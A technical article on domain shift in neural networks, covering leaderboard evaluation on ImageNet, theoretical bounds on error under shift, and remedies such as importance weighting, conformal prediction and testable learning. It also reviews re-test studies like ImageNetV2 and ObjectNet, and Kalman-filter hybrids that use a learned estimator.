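# Domain shift in end-to-end neural networks, and hybrids that place a learned estimator inside a classical algorithm

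## Leaderboards, domain shift, and two ways to use a neural network

Domain shift is a difference between the distribution of the data that a machine-learning model was trained on and the distribution of the data that it is used on. A distribution here is how often each possible input occurs together with each possible correct answer. The problem is most familiar in neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable parameters. Training adjusts the parameters until the outputs match known answers on a collection of examples, and it uses no data outside that collection. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (Kouw and Loog, 2018) gives the example of a hospital that installs a new MRI scanner. The scanner's vendor, calibration and acquisition protocol differ from those of other scanners, so its images differ too, and a system that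 learned to find abnormalities in the other scanners' images will do badly on the new scanner's images.

One response to domain shift is to use the network for the whole task and improve its training. Another is to use it for only a small part of an algorithm that engineers already understand, and fixed equations for the rest. Both proofs and experiments can help determine whether this combination holds up better when the data change, and how much performance it gives up when they do not.

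### How a leaderboard works

Much of the evidence about domain shift concerns image classifiers, because they have the best-known public ranking. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) divides a benchmark into four parts: a learning problem, a dataset with separate training and evaluation portions, a metric, and a leaderboard that ranks models by their scores. In the ImageNet challenge, which ran from 2010 to 2017, the learning problem was to name what a photograph shows. The organisers gathered photographs from Flickr and other search engines, and human workers sorted them into 1,000 classes (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). Each photograph has one official label, however many objects it shows.

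ImageNet's page for the 2017 challenge lists 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. Competitors trained their models on the first group, then sent predictions for the test images to a server, which scored them against labels the competitors never saw. The ImageNet submission policy allows at most two entries a week, which limits how much anyone can tune a model to the hidden labels by trial and error.

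A classifier gives every class a score for each image. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images on which the highest-scoring class matches the official label. The competition used a more lenient measure, top-5 error, which counts a mistake only if the official label is missing from the model's five highest-scoring classes. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014), the paper behind one of the 2014 entries, reports both measures and uses the validation images as the test set in most of its experiments. According to Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, top-1 accuracy on the validation set is still the most commonly reported number in visual recognition, so most published scores are computed on held-out images whose labels anyone can download.

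*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports that the winning top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012 (the year of AlexNet, which turned the field towards deep learning) and 2.25% in 2017, after which the organisers retired the classification track. A trained human has an error rate of about 5% on the same task.

Volkov and colleagues relabelled the whole validation set and judged about 12% of the original labels to be wrong. They measured 91.33% top-1 accuracy for EVA-02, the strongest model in their comparison, leaving out images that show no object from the 1,000 classes. Their figures imply that about 4,150 of the scored images had wrong labels, and that EVA-02 must have given the *wrong* official label on roughly a third of them to score this high. Perhaps the model confuses the same snakes and dogs that the original annotators confused, or perhaps it learned the dataset's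 labelling habits along with the objects. Either way, part of a leaderboard score measures agreement with one particular dataset.

### What a held-out score assumes

For a model f and n held-out images xᵢ with labels yᵢ, the measured error is an average:

measured error = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. What a user wants to know is the expected error, the average of ℓ over an endless supply of new images. Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions that together let the measured error stand in for the expected one. The held-out images must be independent of the model. They must be independent samples from one and the same distribution, the distribution from which the new images will also come. And there must be enough of them.

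The last condition is easy to satisfy. Kouw and Loog quote a standard bound: with probability at least 1 − δ,

expected error − measured error ≤ √[ (ln N + ln(2/δ)) / 2n ]

where N is the number of candidate models. Take one model, fixed before anyone looks at the 50,000 validation images, and set δ to 0.05. The right-hand side comes to about 0.6 percentage points. If a laboratory picks the best of 1,000 such models, it rises only to about 1.0 point, far less than the losses that re-tests on newly collected images have found.

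The formula has no term for a difference between the held-out images and next year's images, because it is derived on the assumption that both come from the same distribution. When that assumption fails, the bound holds only for the old distribution. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that nobody can test the assumption directly. It can fail even within a benchmark. Volkov and colleagues cite earlier work that found a shift between ImageNet's training and validation sets.

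### Three kinds of shift

Write p for the distribution of the training data and q for the distribution in use, with x for the input and y for the correct label. The probability of meeting a given pair factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(y|x) p(x) = p(x|y) p(y)

Each of the three standard kinds of shift changes one of these factors.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the correct answer for any given input stays the same, so q(x) ≠ p(x) while q(y|x) = p(y|x). *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the example of a classifier trained on photos of cats and dogs and then tested on cartoons. The correct label for a cartoon cat is still "cat", but the image is unlike any in the training set.

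In label shift, the classes become more or less common but each class looks the same as before: q(y) ≠ p(y), while q(x|y) = p(x|y). Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia detector trained on chest X-rays in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease, and still used in January, during an outbreak. Pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray in both months. Suppose a certain shadow is 100 times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it. By Bayes' rule, a patient with the shadow has about a 9% chance of pneumonia when the prevalence is 0.1%, and about an 84% chance when it is 5%. A network trained in August will still report about 9% at the higher prevalence.

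Concept shift is a change in the distribution of labels for a given input, q(y|x) ≠ p(y|x). Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of names for soft drinks, which vary across the United States, so the same drink needs a different label in a different region.

The terminology is not quite settled. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) uses "concept drift" only when p(x) stays fixed. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses it for any change in p(y|x), which would include the January outbreak, since the shadow now means something different for the patient. Real shifts also combine different kinds. A new hospital, for example, may have both a different scanner and sicker patients.

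All of these shifts are natural. They come from seasons, places, equipment and customs. Adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make the model fail while still looking ordinary, are a separate subject. The usual defence, which Yang and colleagues describe, is to search for the worst small alteration of each training image and train on the result. Natural shifts can be much larger, as from photographs to cartoons, and they aren't chosen to make the classifier fail, so success against crafted inputs does not by itself imply success under natural shift. The two can overlap. Spammers rewrite their messages to get past filters, and to the filter's owner the effect looks like ordinary drift.

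### Two ways to estimate a vehicle's position

A car may need to track its position from noisy sensor readings. *Model-Based Deep Learning* (2020) treats such a task as a search for a rule that maps an observed input to an estimate of an unknown quantity. The designer must choose where that rule comes from.

An end-to-end network learns from data every step that turns sensor readings into coordinates. It even has to learn from examples that distance equals speed multiplied by time.

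A hybrid takes most of the rule from physics. Suppose that one second ago the car was at the 100-metre mark, moving at 20 metres per second. The equation of motion predicts 120 metres. A satellite receiver, which is somewhat unreliable, reads 126. The hybrid computes

estimate = prediction + k × (reading − prediction)

and the network supplies only k, a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how far to trust the reading. With k = 0.25 the estimate is 121.5 metres. A person can check every other step by hand.

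Systems of this sort are usually built around a Kalman filter, a classical procedure that alternates between predicting and correcting in this way. Brossard, Barrau and Bonnabel (2019), in *AI-IMU Dead-Reckoning*, tracked cars using only an inertial measurement unit, which senses acceleration and rotation. Their network sets the filter's noise parameters, which describe how much error to expect, and the filter does everything else. On KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings, the average error was 1.10%, or roughly a metre of drift for every hundred metres driven. This was competitive with leading methods that use laser scanners or stereo cameras. *Spiking Neural-Invariant Kalman Fusion for Accurate Localization Using Low-Cost IMUs* (2026) divides the work in the same way but uses a newer type of network. In KalmanNet, the network outputs the equivalent of k itself. *Change-Aware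 Self-Adaptive AI-Aided Kalman Filters With Neural Change Point Detection* (2026) builds on that design.

Hybrids are not always useful or possible, which complicates any comparison. Where engineers know the equations fully and the noise follows a bell curve, the classical filter is already reliable and a network has little to add. In *AI-Aided Kalman Filters*, Shlezinger, Revach and colleagues (2024) therefore present hybrids as a tool for motion that engineers only partly understand. For other problems, there may be no equations at all. *Model-Based Deep Learning* (2023) argues that end-to-end networks lack the reliability, interpretability and generalisation of model-based methods, but attributes their success in computer vision to the scarcity of accurate statistical models in that field. A hybrid position tracker that survives a domain shift is therefore poor evidence that a hybrid image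 classifier would too, or that anyone could build one.

### What a guarantee is

A guarantee is a property that somebody has proved to hold under stated conditions. Some guarantees are unconditional, meaning they hold whatever the learned component outputs. For example, if the programmer of the position tracker clips k to the range from 0 to 1, the estimate will lie between 120 and 126 metres whatever the network outputs. Such a guarantee may still be weak. If the receiver is wrong and the wheels are slipping, every value in that range can be far from the true position. Conditional guarantees hold only if the learned component has some stated property, which somebody must enforce or check.

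A proof of convergence shows that the results of repeating a step many times settle on a value, but not that the value is correct. For example, repeatedly halving a number and adding 1 leads to 2 from any starting point, even if the right answer is 3.

Physical admissibility means that the output obeys a physical law. For example, a fluid simulation can divide space into cells and move fluid between neighbours, always taking from one cell exactly what it adds to the next. If a network predicts the amounts to move, the total mass stays the same however inaccurate the predictions are, though the predicted flow may still be wrong.

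Bounded cost means a limit on the time, money or other resources an algorithm uses. If a program tries a network's suggestion for one second, checks it, and falls back on a classical solver when the check fails, it takes at most slightly over a second longer than the solver alone. Proofs often express such limits as a worst-case ratio, the largest factor by which an algorithm's cost can exceed the best possible cost.

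Accuracy, the property that most users care about, is the hardest to guarantee under shift. Kouw and Loog's bound guarantees accuracy only if no shift occurs. Lipton and colleagues prove that, for one kind of shift, their method can recover the new prevalence of pneumonia from unlabelled January X-rays, and that the estimate becomes more exact as the data grow. The proof assumes that the shift is a pure label shift, that every class present in January was also present in the training data, and that the detector's confusion matrix is invertible. An engineer can check the matrix on labelled training data. But the guarantee also depends on a medical judgement that pneumonia looks the same in both months, as pure label shift requires.

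### Kinds of evidence

A proof covers every case that meets its conditions, including data that nobody has collected yet. Somebody still has to measure whether a particular hospital or road meets those conditions, because the proof cannot establish that.

The simplest measurement is a re-test, in which researchers collect new images and run existing models on them unchanged. This shows how much accuracy the models lose but seldom why, since new images tend to differ from old ones in several ways at once. To find the cause, researchers run training experiments in which they change one ingredient, such as the backgrounds in the training photographs, keep the rest fixed, and compare the resulting networks. The causal conclusion is firm for the experimental set-up, which is often smaller and tidier than anything in commercial use. Records of deployed systems show what happened to actual patients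 or in actual fields, but so much varies between sites that it is difficult to isolate a single cause, and the evidence omits sites that keep no records.

The central evidence for hybrids comes from head-to-head comparisons, in which researchers put a hybrid and an end-to-end network through the same shift and report which loses less performance. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the end-to-end network received equal training data and equally careful tuning, which is worth checking whenever the hybrid's inventors ran the test. The hardest test is to use the models in unprecedented conditions, such as a climate warmer than any in the training records. The shift is then certain, but no observations of the future exist, so researchers have to score the models against physics-based simulations or against past extremes that they kept out of training.

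## What theory says about a classifier under shift

A held-out score has no term for shift. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues supplied one: Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, bound a classifier's error on a new distribution by its error on the old one plus two further quantities. They call the distribution of the training data the source domain and the distribution in use the target domain. Their theorem covers tasks with two possible labels, and a fixed family of rules from which training picks one, such as all the possible parameter settings of one network. For every rule h in the family,

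target error(h) ≤ source error(h) + ½d + λ

Source error is what a leaderboard estimates.

The divergence d compares source and target inputs without using labels. Any two rules in the family disagree on some fraction of source images and some fraction of target images. The largest difference between these two fractions, over all pairs of rules, is ½d. A change to the images that leaves all of these fractions the same, such as a slight brightening that changes no rule's output, adds nothing to d.

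The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single rule in the family can achieve. It is large when the two domains require different rules, as with soft drinks whose names vary by region.

To prove the bound, let h* be the rule that achieves λ. Whenever h mislabels a target image, either h* is also wrong or the two rules disagree, so the target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus their rate of disagreement on target images. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on source images by at most ½d. The rules can disagree on a source image only if one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement on source images is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these three inequalities gives the bound.

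A leaderboard contains no target images, so it gives no information about d or λ. With unlabelled target images, d can be approximated. Ben-David and colleagues suggest training a second classifier to tell source images from target images. The better it does, the larger the divergence. Stavropoulos (2026) notes in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* that λ cannot in general be estimated without target labels. Anyone with enough target labels could skip the bound and measure the target error directly.

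### A classifier with two cues

Suppose a classifier has to tell apart two equally common species of animal, one of which lives mostly in forest and the other mostly in grassland. It can use two cues, the animal's shape and the background, which err independently. The shape indicates the correct species 90% of the time. The background does so 95% of the time in the training photographs, which were taken in the wild, but only 50% of the time in the zoo where the classifier is used.

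The best way to combine independent cues is to weight each by its log odds, the logarithm of how many times more often it is right than wrong. In training the background gets ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 and the shape gets ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20. When the cues agree, the weights don't matter. When they disagree, the larger weight wins, and that is always the background. So the best possible classifier for the training data gives the same answers as the background cue alone. It scores 95% in the wild and 50% in the zoo, while a classifier that used only shape would score 90% in both places and rank five points lower on the leaderboard. Training worked exactly as intended here. (Whether real networks behave like this is a matter for experiments on shortcuts.)

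To apply the bound, let the family contain just these two rules, "follow the background" and "follow the shape". They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong:

- in the wild: 0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.14
- in the zoo: 0.90 × 0.50 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.50

Half the divergence is therefore 0.36. The shape rule has a combined error of 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 and the background rule one of 0.05 + 0.50 = 0.55, so λ is 0.20. For the background rule the bound comes to

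0.05 + 0.36 + 0.20 = 0.61

against a true error of 0.50. That is fairly close. For the shape rule it comes to 0.66, against a true error of 0.10. The last two terms are the same for every rule in the family, so the bound can only rank rules by source error, as a leaderboard does. In this case that ranking is the wrong way round.

### Why every guarantee needs an assumption

Before any labels arrive from the zoo, the classifier's owner can see only that the background and shape cues now disagree on half of the photographs, up from 14%. The same would happen if the new photographs had come from a drone flying over the wild, with the background still right 95% of the time but the shape right only 50% of the time. In both cases the four possible combinations of cue readings are equally common, so no number of unlabelled photographs can tell the cases apart. Yet the background rule is right 50%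 of the time in the zoo and 95% of the time from the drone, while the shape rule is right 90% of the time in the zoo and 50% of the time from the drone.

The owner can hedge between background and shape. Stavropoulos proves a sharper bound that drops the source error of h and also covers rules that act at random. For this example, the bound favours a classifier that follows the background in 55% of disagreements and the shape in the rest. That classifier errs on 32% of the zoo photographs, where the bound is 37.5%, and would err on about 25% of the drone photographs. Both error rates are still poor, but the owner no longer risks an error rate of 50%.

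*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) considers three assumptions: that the unlabelled images of the two domains are similar, that some rule in the family does well in both, and that the shift is a pure covariate shift. It proves that if either of the first two fails, no learning algorithm that lacks target labels is guaranteed to succeed under the remaining assumptions.

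Even under pure covariate shift, where the correct labels never change, a classifier trained on the source data can have a high error on the target. Zhao (2026) gives a simple argument for this in *From Approximation to Emergence*. Suppose cartoons never occur in training but do occur in use, and there are two possible worlds whose correct labels are opposite on cartoons and the same on all other images. The training data are identical in both worlds, so any algorithm produces the same classifier in both. Each of its answers on a cartoon is wrong in one of the worlds, so in at least one world it mislabels at least half of the cartoons. If 40% of the target images are cartoons, its error in that world is at least 20%.

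More data may not solve the problem of domain shift. Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples* that, even under very strong assumptions about how the domains relate, the number of examples needed grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. Most of those examples can be unlabelled, which makes them cheaper to collect.

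So no method can guarantee accuracy under shift without assumptions. Each method below obtains a guarantee by adding an assumption, giving a less specific answer or being allowed to abstain.

### Importance weighting

Importance weighting is a remedy for covariate shift. It multiplies the error on each training image by

w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

the ratio of how often such an image occurs in use to how often it occurs in training. If fog appears in 2% of the training images and 20% of the target images, each foggy training image counts ten times. Provided that correct labels stay the same and that everything found in the target domain also occurs in the source domain, the expected weighted error on source images equals the target error. A version for label shift weights by label instead: in the earlier pneumonia example, where prevalence rises from 0.1% to 5%, each X-ray with pneumonia would count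 50 times.

The method becomes unreliable when the weights are large. Suppose half of the target images are of a kind that makes up only 10 of the 10,000 training images. Those ten images then carry half the total weight, and a few unusual ones can decide the result. If the training set contains no images of that kind, weighting cannot make up for their absence.

A change in the correct labels is worse, because the weighted figures still look reasonable. In the two-cue example, the owner can observe only whether the cues agree in each photograph. Disagreements rise from 14% of photographs in training to 50% in the zoo, so each disagreement in the training set gets a weight of about 3.6 and each agreement about 0.58. The weighted training error is then 16% for the background rule and 34% for the shape rule, but their true errors in the zoo are 50% and 10%.

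Weighting makes the rates of disagreement equal, which reduces the divergence to zero and lowers the total of the two terms the owner can estimate from 0.41 to 0.164. But λ, which the owner can't see, rises from 0.20 to 0.442, so the bound barely changes, from 0.61 to 0.606. Stavropoulos points out that reweighting can raise λ by an arbitrary amount in this way. The impossibility theorems of Ben David and colleagues also include pairs of tasks that look identical in the available data, where weighting greatly improves learning on one task and badly damages it on the other.

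### Conformal prediction and the shift budget

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels for each image instead of a single label. It guarantees that the set contains the correct label with a chosen probability, say 90%, called the coverage.

In the simplest version, an engineer sets aside 1,000 labelled images for calibration and scores each as one minus the probability that the network assigned to the correct label. The 901st smallest score becomes the threshold, and the prediction set for a new image contains every label that would score at or below it. If the new image comes from the same distribution as the calibration images, its true label's score is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the ranking. The set therefore contains the true label with a probability of at least 901/1,001, or just over 90%.

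The argument holds for any network, though a poor one produces larger sets. But the places in the ranking are equally likely only if there is no shift. When the new images are harder, high scores become more common, so the old threshold is too low and the guarantee no longer holds.

*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measures how far coverage falls for ResNet-152, a standard image classifier. The test data came from ImageNet-C, which consists of ImageNet validation images with artificial corruptions at five levels of severity. With clean images for both calibration and testing, coverage was 90.1% and the average prediction set contained 1.8 labels. With clean calibration images and test images with added noise, coverage was 87% at the mildest level and 50% at the most severe.

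Assuming a shift budget, an upper limit on how much the scores can change, can restore the guarantee. One version allows any score to move by up to 0.002 and another 2% of the scores to change in any way. The method then targets about 92% coverage on the calibration images and adds 0.002 to the threshold. On images with mild motion blur, this raised coverage from 87.4% to 90.7% and the median set size from 1.8 labels to 2.5. A stricter variant, designed to also protect against an unlucky draw of calibration images, reached 96.0% coverage with a median of 6.8 labels.

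These results somewhat overstate the method's performance. Long and colleagues chose the budget so that coverage would reach 90% at the mildest level of corruption, and checking that requires labelled images from the shifted distribution, which someone facing an unknown shift doesn't have. At higher severities the same budget was too small, and coverage fell for every method. A larger budget would raise coverage but also enlarge the prediction sets. In the extreme, each set would contain all 1,000 labels, which guarantees coverage but gives no information about the correct label.

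### Testable learning

*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) proposes an algorithm that receives labelled source examples and unlabelled target examples, then either accepts and outputs a classifier or rejects the target data. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues) gives the example of a model that learns collision risk for self-driving cars in a big city and is then used in the suburbs.

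The algorithm must meet two conditions, each with high probability. Soundness requires that the classifier's target error be below a chosen limit if the algorithm accepts. Completeness requires that the algorithm accept if the source and target inputs have the same distribution. Without completeness, an algorithm could satisfy soundness by never accepting. Neither condition restricts the target distribution, which is unusual in this field.

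One of their algorithms compares moments, which are averages of the inputs and of products of up to k inputs. If any moment differs too much between the source and target examples, the algorithm rejects. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the labelled data and uses its sign as the label. This works because the squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. If the moments match and the fitted polynomial is close, on source data, to a polynomial that approximates the true rule well, the two polynomials are also close on target data.

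Acceptance guarantees a small target error only if one rule in the family labels both domains perfectly. Otherwise, the error limit grows in proportion to λ, and Klivans and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this. In the two-cue example, the usual form of the condition allows an error of at most λ plus the best source error plus a small margin, which is about 25% for the zoo and 15% for the drone. No single classifier meets both limits, and the algorithm can't distinguish the two cases, so it has to refuse. This protects the zoo's owner from a bad classifier, but it also denies the drone's owner a good one. Completeness doesn't prevent this, since it applies only when there is no shift.

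The positive results also cover fairly simple rules, such as flat boundaries and decision trees, with training inputs that follow a convenient distribution such as a bell curve. More recent algorithms handle networks with one hidden layer, also under conditions on the training data. Photographs are very different from these settings. A colour image 224 pixels square contains 150,528 numbers, so even k = 2 would mean comparing about 11 billion averages.

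Some condition on the training data is probably unavoidable. In *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) compare algorithms that reject a whole target dataset with algorithms that reject individual inputs. The second kind would be more useful in a clinic that wants to refer only the unusual cases to a doctor. They show how to build the second kind efficiently from the first. Rejecting a dataset means that the algorithm has detected some difference between source and target data, and repeating the test on smaller and smaller regions locates the unfamiliar inputs. The two tasks are therefore about equally hard. For arbitrary training distributions, both are hard even when the boundary between classes is flat, because a fast algorithm for either would also solve a long-standing problem in learning theory that has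 no known efficient solution.

### The size of real losses

None of these theorems predicts how much accuracy a particular network will lose. The bound of Ben-David and colleagues is an upper limit, and the shape rule showed how far below it the true error can lie. In practice the limit is looser still, because d has to come from a finite sample. The full theorem adds a correction,

4 √[ (2v ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m ]

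where m is the number of unlabelled images from each domain, 1 − δ is the probability that the bound holds, and v measures the flexibility of the family (it is the largest number of images that the rules can label in every possible way). With 50,000 images from each domain, δ = 0.05 and v = 10, the correction is already about 0.27. With v = 1,000 it is 2.7, and no error rate can exceed 1. Image networks are far more flexible than that.

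The apparent size of a shift also doesn't determine how much it changes the error. Long and colleagues also predicted where vehicles would be six seconds later by assuming that each one kept its speed and heading. The 90th-percentile error differed by only 0.2 metres between Boston and Singapore, but it rose from 20.2 metres for vehicles driving straight to 29.7 metres for vehicles making a turn.

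## Re-tests of leaderboard models on new images

Researchers cannot predict from theory how much accuracy a particular network will lose under domain shift, so they measure the drop by re-testing the network. For ImageNet classifiers, they compare accuracy on new images with accuracy on the original validation images.

### ImageNetV2

The re-test with the least domain shift would use new photographs from the original distribution. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to match that distribution as closely as possible by repeating ImageNet's procedure. They searched Flickr again and kept only photographs from about the same years as the originals. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then looked at grids of 48 candidate images for a class and selected the ones that showed it. At least ten workers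 judged each image, and the image's selection frequency is the share of them who selected it.

The grids also contained some of the original validation images, so those had selection frequencies too. For each class, Recht and colleagues drew ten new images whose selection frequencies followed the same distribution as the originals', then removed mislabelled images by hand. The test set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 images.

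They ran more than 60 classifiers on it, and every one lost a lot of accuracy, typically 11 to 14 percentage points. PNASNet, the best of them on the original images, fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. The ranking hardly changed. A straight line summarises the results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

with both accuracies in per cent. For ResNet-152, which scored 78.3% on the original images, the line predicts 66.7%. The measured figure was 67.0%.

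Chance cannot explain the drop, because the margin of error with 10,000 images is about one point. The slope of 1.11 is also evidence against the explanation that researchers inflated the scores by tuning their models to the same public validation images for years. If they had, the later models, which had more tuning behind them, should have improved less on the new images than on the old ones, but they improved slightly more. As Recht and colleagues point out, this doesn't rule out a kind of tuning that inflates every model's score by the same amount.

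That leaves a difference between the old and new images. To see how easily one could arise, Recht and colleagues built two more test sets from the same pool of candidates. One used only images with a selection frequency of at least 0.7, and the other used the ten most frequently selected images in each class. Average accuracy was 3.2 points below the original on the first set and 2.1 points above it on the second. All three new test sets came from Flickr and had correct labels, yet average accuracy varied between them by about 14 points. The accuracies of the convolutional networks in the study spanned roughly the same range, excluding AlexNet and a few models of similar accuracy.

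Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that the matching was biased. A selection frequency based on about ten workers is a noisy estimate. If many candidate images are unclear, some will by chance get a higher frequency than they would with more workers, and will then be matched with original images that are clearer. After measuring the frequencies again and correcting for this bias, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that only 3.6 points (±1.5) of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Most of the drop therefore reflects a shift towards less clear images, which the designers of the test had tried to avoid.

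### ObjectNet and the other variants

Other test sets introduce a shift on purpose. For *ObjectNet* (2019), Barbu, Mayo and colleagues paid people to photograph objects in their own homes. Random instructions set the object's rotation, the background and the camera's viewpoint, so a chair might be lying on its side in a bathroom. ImageNet mostly shows objects in typical positions and against typical backgrounds. ObjectNet has 50,000 images in 313 classes, 113 of which overlap with ImageNet. On those 113 classes, six leading classifiers from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet.

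*ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) argues that many of the photographs show cluttered scenes with several objects, while the classifiers were designed to name only one. A classifier that correctly names the table under a teapot gets no credit. This exaggerates the drop but doesn't explain all of it. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) cites a reanalysis that allowed for label problems and still found a substantial drop.

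Four more variants are in common use. ImageNet-C applies 15 artificial corruptions, such as noise, blur and fog, to the validation images. ImageNet-R contains artistic renditions of the classes, and ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings. ImageNet-A consists of photographs from Flickr and other sites that the network ResNet-50 had misclassified.

ImageNet-A includes only images that ResNet-50 misclassifies. Taori and colleagues found that weaker models also scored close to chance, while accuracy rose steeply among stronger ones. An early score near zero therefore reflects how the images were chosen more than how often a classifier would fail on ordinary photographs.

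### Effective robustness

A better score on shifted images may only mean that a model is better at classifying images in general. To separate the two, Taori and colleagues define effective robustness as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where acc₁ is the accuracy of model f on the standard test set, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted one, and β gives the shifted accuracy that ordinary models with the same standard accuracy achieve. A model on the trend line has an effective robustness of zero.

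Suppose that model A scores 80% on ImageNet and 75% on ImageNetV2, while model B scores 90% and 76%. The straight line fitted in the ImageNetV2 study predicts ImageNetV2 scores of 68.6% for A and 79.7% for B. Effective robustness is the actual score minus the predicted one, so it is +6.4 points for A and −3.7 points for B. B is still the better choice for someone who only wants the highest accuracy on the new images, because it is more accurate than A on both test sets.

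Taori and colleagues tested 204 classifiers under 213 conditions. The classifiers included 78 standard models, 86 that used a technique meant to improve robustness, and 30 trained on far more data than ImageNet provides. Most of the techniques gave no effective robustness on natural shifts. Robustness to artificial changes, such as added noise, at best weakly predicted robustness to natural ones.

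Larger and more varied training sets helped in several cases, but only a little. Among the more accurate models, a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes gained 2.1 points of effective robustness, and models trained on a billion Instagram images gained 1.5. A ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23, so quantity alone was not enough. (Which properties of the training data matter is a question for training experiments.)

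Effective robustness can also rise while a model gets worse. One test scored each classifier on its worst frame from a short stretch of video whose frames look nearly identical to a person. On one dataset of this kind, models trained to resist adversarial examples had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but their accuracy on the worst frames averaged 8.5 points lower than that of the same kind of model without this training. They had lost so much accuracy on ordinary frames that the trend line predicted an even lower score. Taori and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting relative robustness, which is the change in accuracy on the shifted data compared with a model without the training.

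### Accuracy on the line

The trend line is surprising because the theoretical bound on target error allows two models with equal source error to have very different target errors. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained and tested more than 3,000 models to find out how often this happens. For each pair of datasets, they plotted out-of-distribution accuracy against in-distribution accuracy on a scale, described below, that stretches differences near 0% and 100%.

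On many pairs of test sets, the points for different models lay almost exactly on a line. A straight line explained 99.6% of the variation (R²) for 219 models on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, and 98.4% for 162 models that classified satellite images from later years. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small images, nearest-neighbour methods and other older techniques fell on the same line as deep networks. Training for longer, using more of the data or changing a network's size moved a model along the line but not off it.

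Recht and colleagues had proposed a simple model of how such lines could arise. Give each image a difficulty τ and each classifier a skill s, and suppose that the classifier gets the image right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. If the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the classifier's accuracy is

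accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

Applying the inverse function Φ⁻¹ to both sides turns accuracy into a linear function of skill. Miller and colleagues plotted accuracy on this scale, called the probit scale. Accuracy on a second test set is also linear in skill on this scale, so the two accuracies lie on a line when plotted against each other.

For example, if the new images are hard enough to lower every probit score by 0.35, accuracy falls from 80% to 69% for one classifier and from 60% to 46% for another. These losses are very close to those on ImageNetV2. Recht and colleagues offer the model as an illustration, not as the true explanation. It assumes that the same images are hard for every classifier, which is plausible when the classifiers have learned similar cues from similar data. The assumption fails in the earlier example of animals in the wild and in a zoo, because zoo photographs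 are hard for a classifier that relies on the background but easy for one that relies on shape.

### Exceptions to the line

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions to this relationship. In Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images from several hospitals, the task is to detect tumours. Models with 95% accuracy on images from the training hospitals ranged from about 50% (no better than guessing) to 95% on images from a new hospital. The relationship was also weaker for some artificial corruptions, such as added noise.

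The line can even slope downwards. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) reports several real datasets on which models that did better in distribution did worse out of distribution. Many studies choose which version of a model to keep by its accuracy in distribution, so on such datasets they will discard the most robust versions before testing them out of distribution. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data together with irrelevant input features can be enough to reverse the slope, and proves a lower bound on the resulting error for linear classifiers.

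A positive correlation between accuracy in and out of distribution can also hide a negative one on most of the test images. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models to tell chest X-rays with a medical finding from those without one, then tested them on 71,433 X-rays from a different source. Across the models, accuracies in and out of distribution had a correlation of 0.86. The researchers then used an optimisation procedure to find a large group of the new X-rays with as low a correlation as possible. The resulting group of 55,000 images (77% of the total) had a correlation of −0.60. The other 23% must therefore have produced the whole positive correlation.

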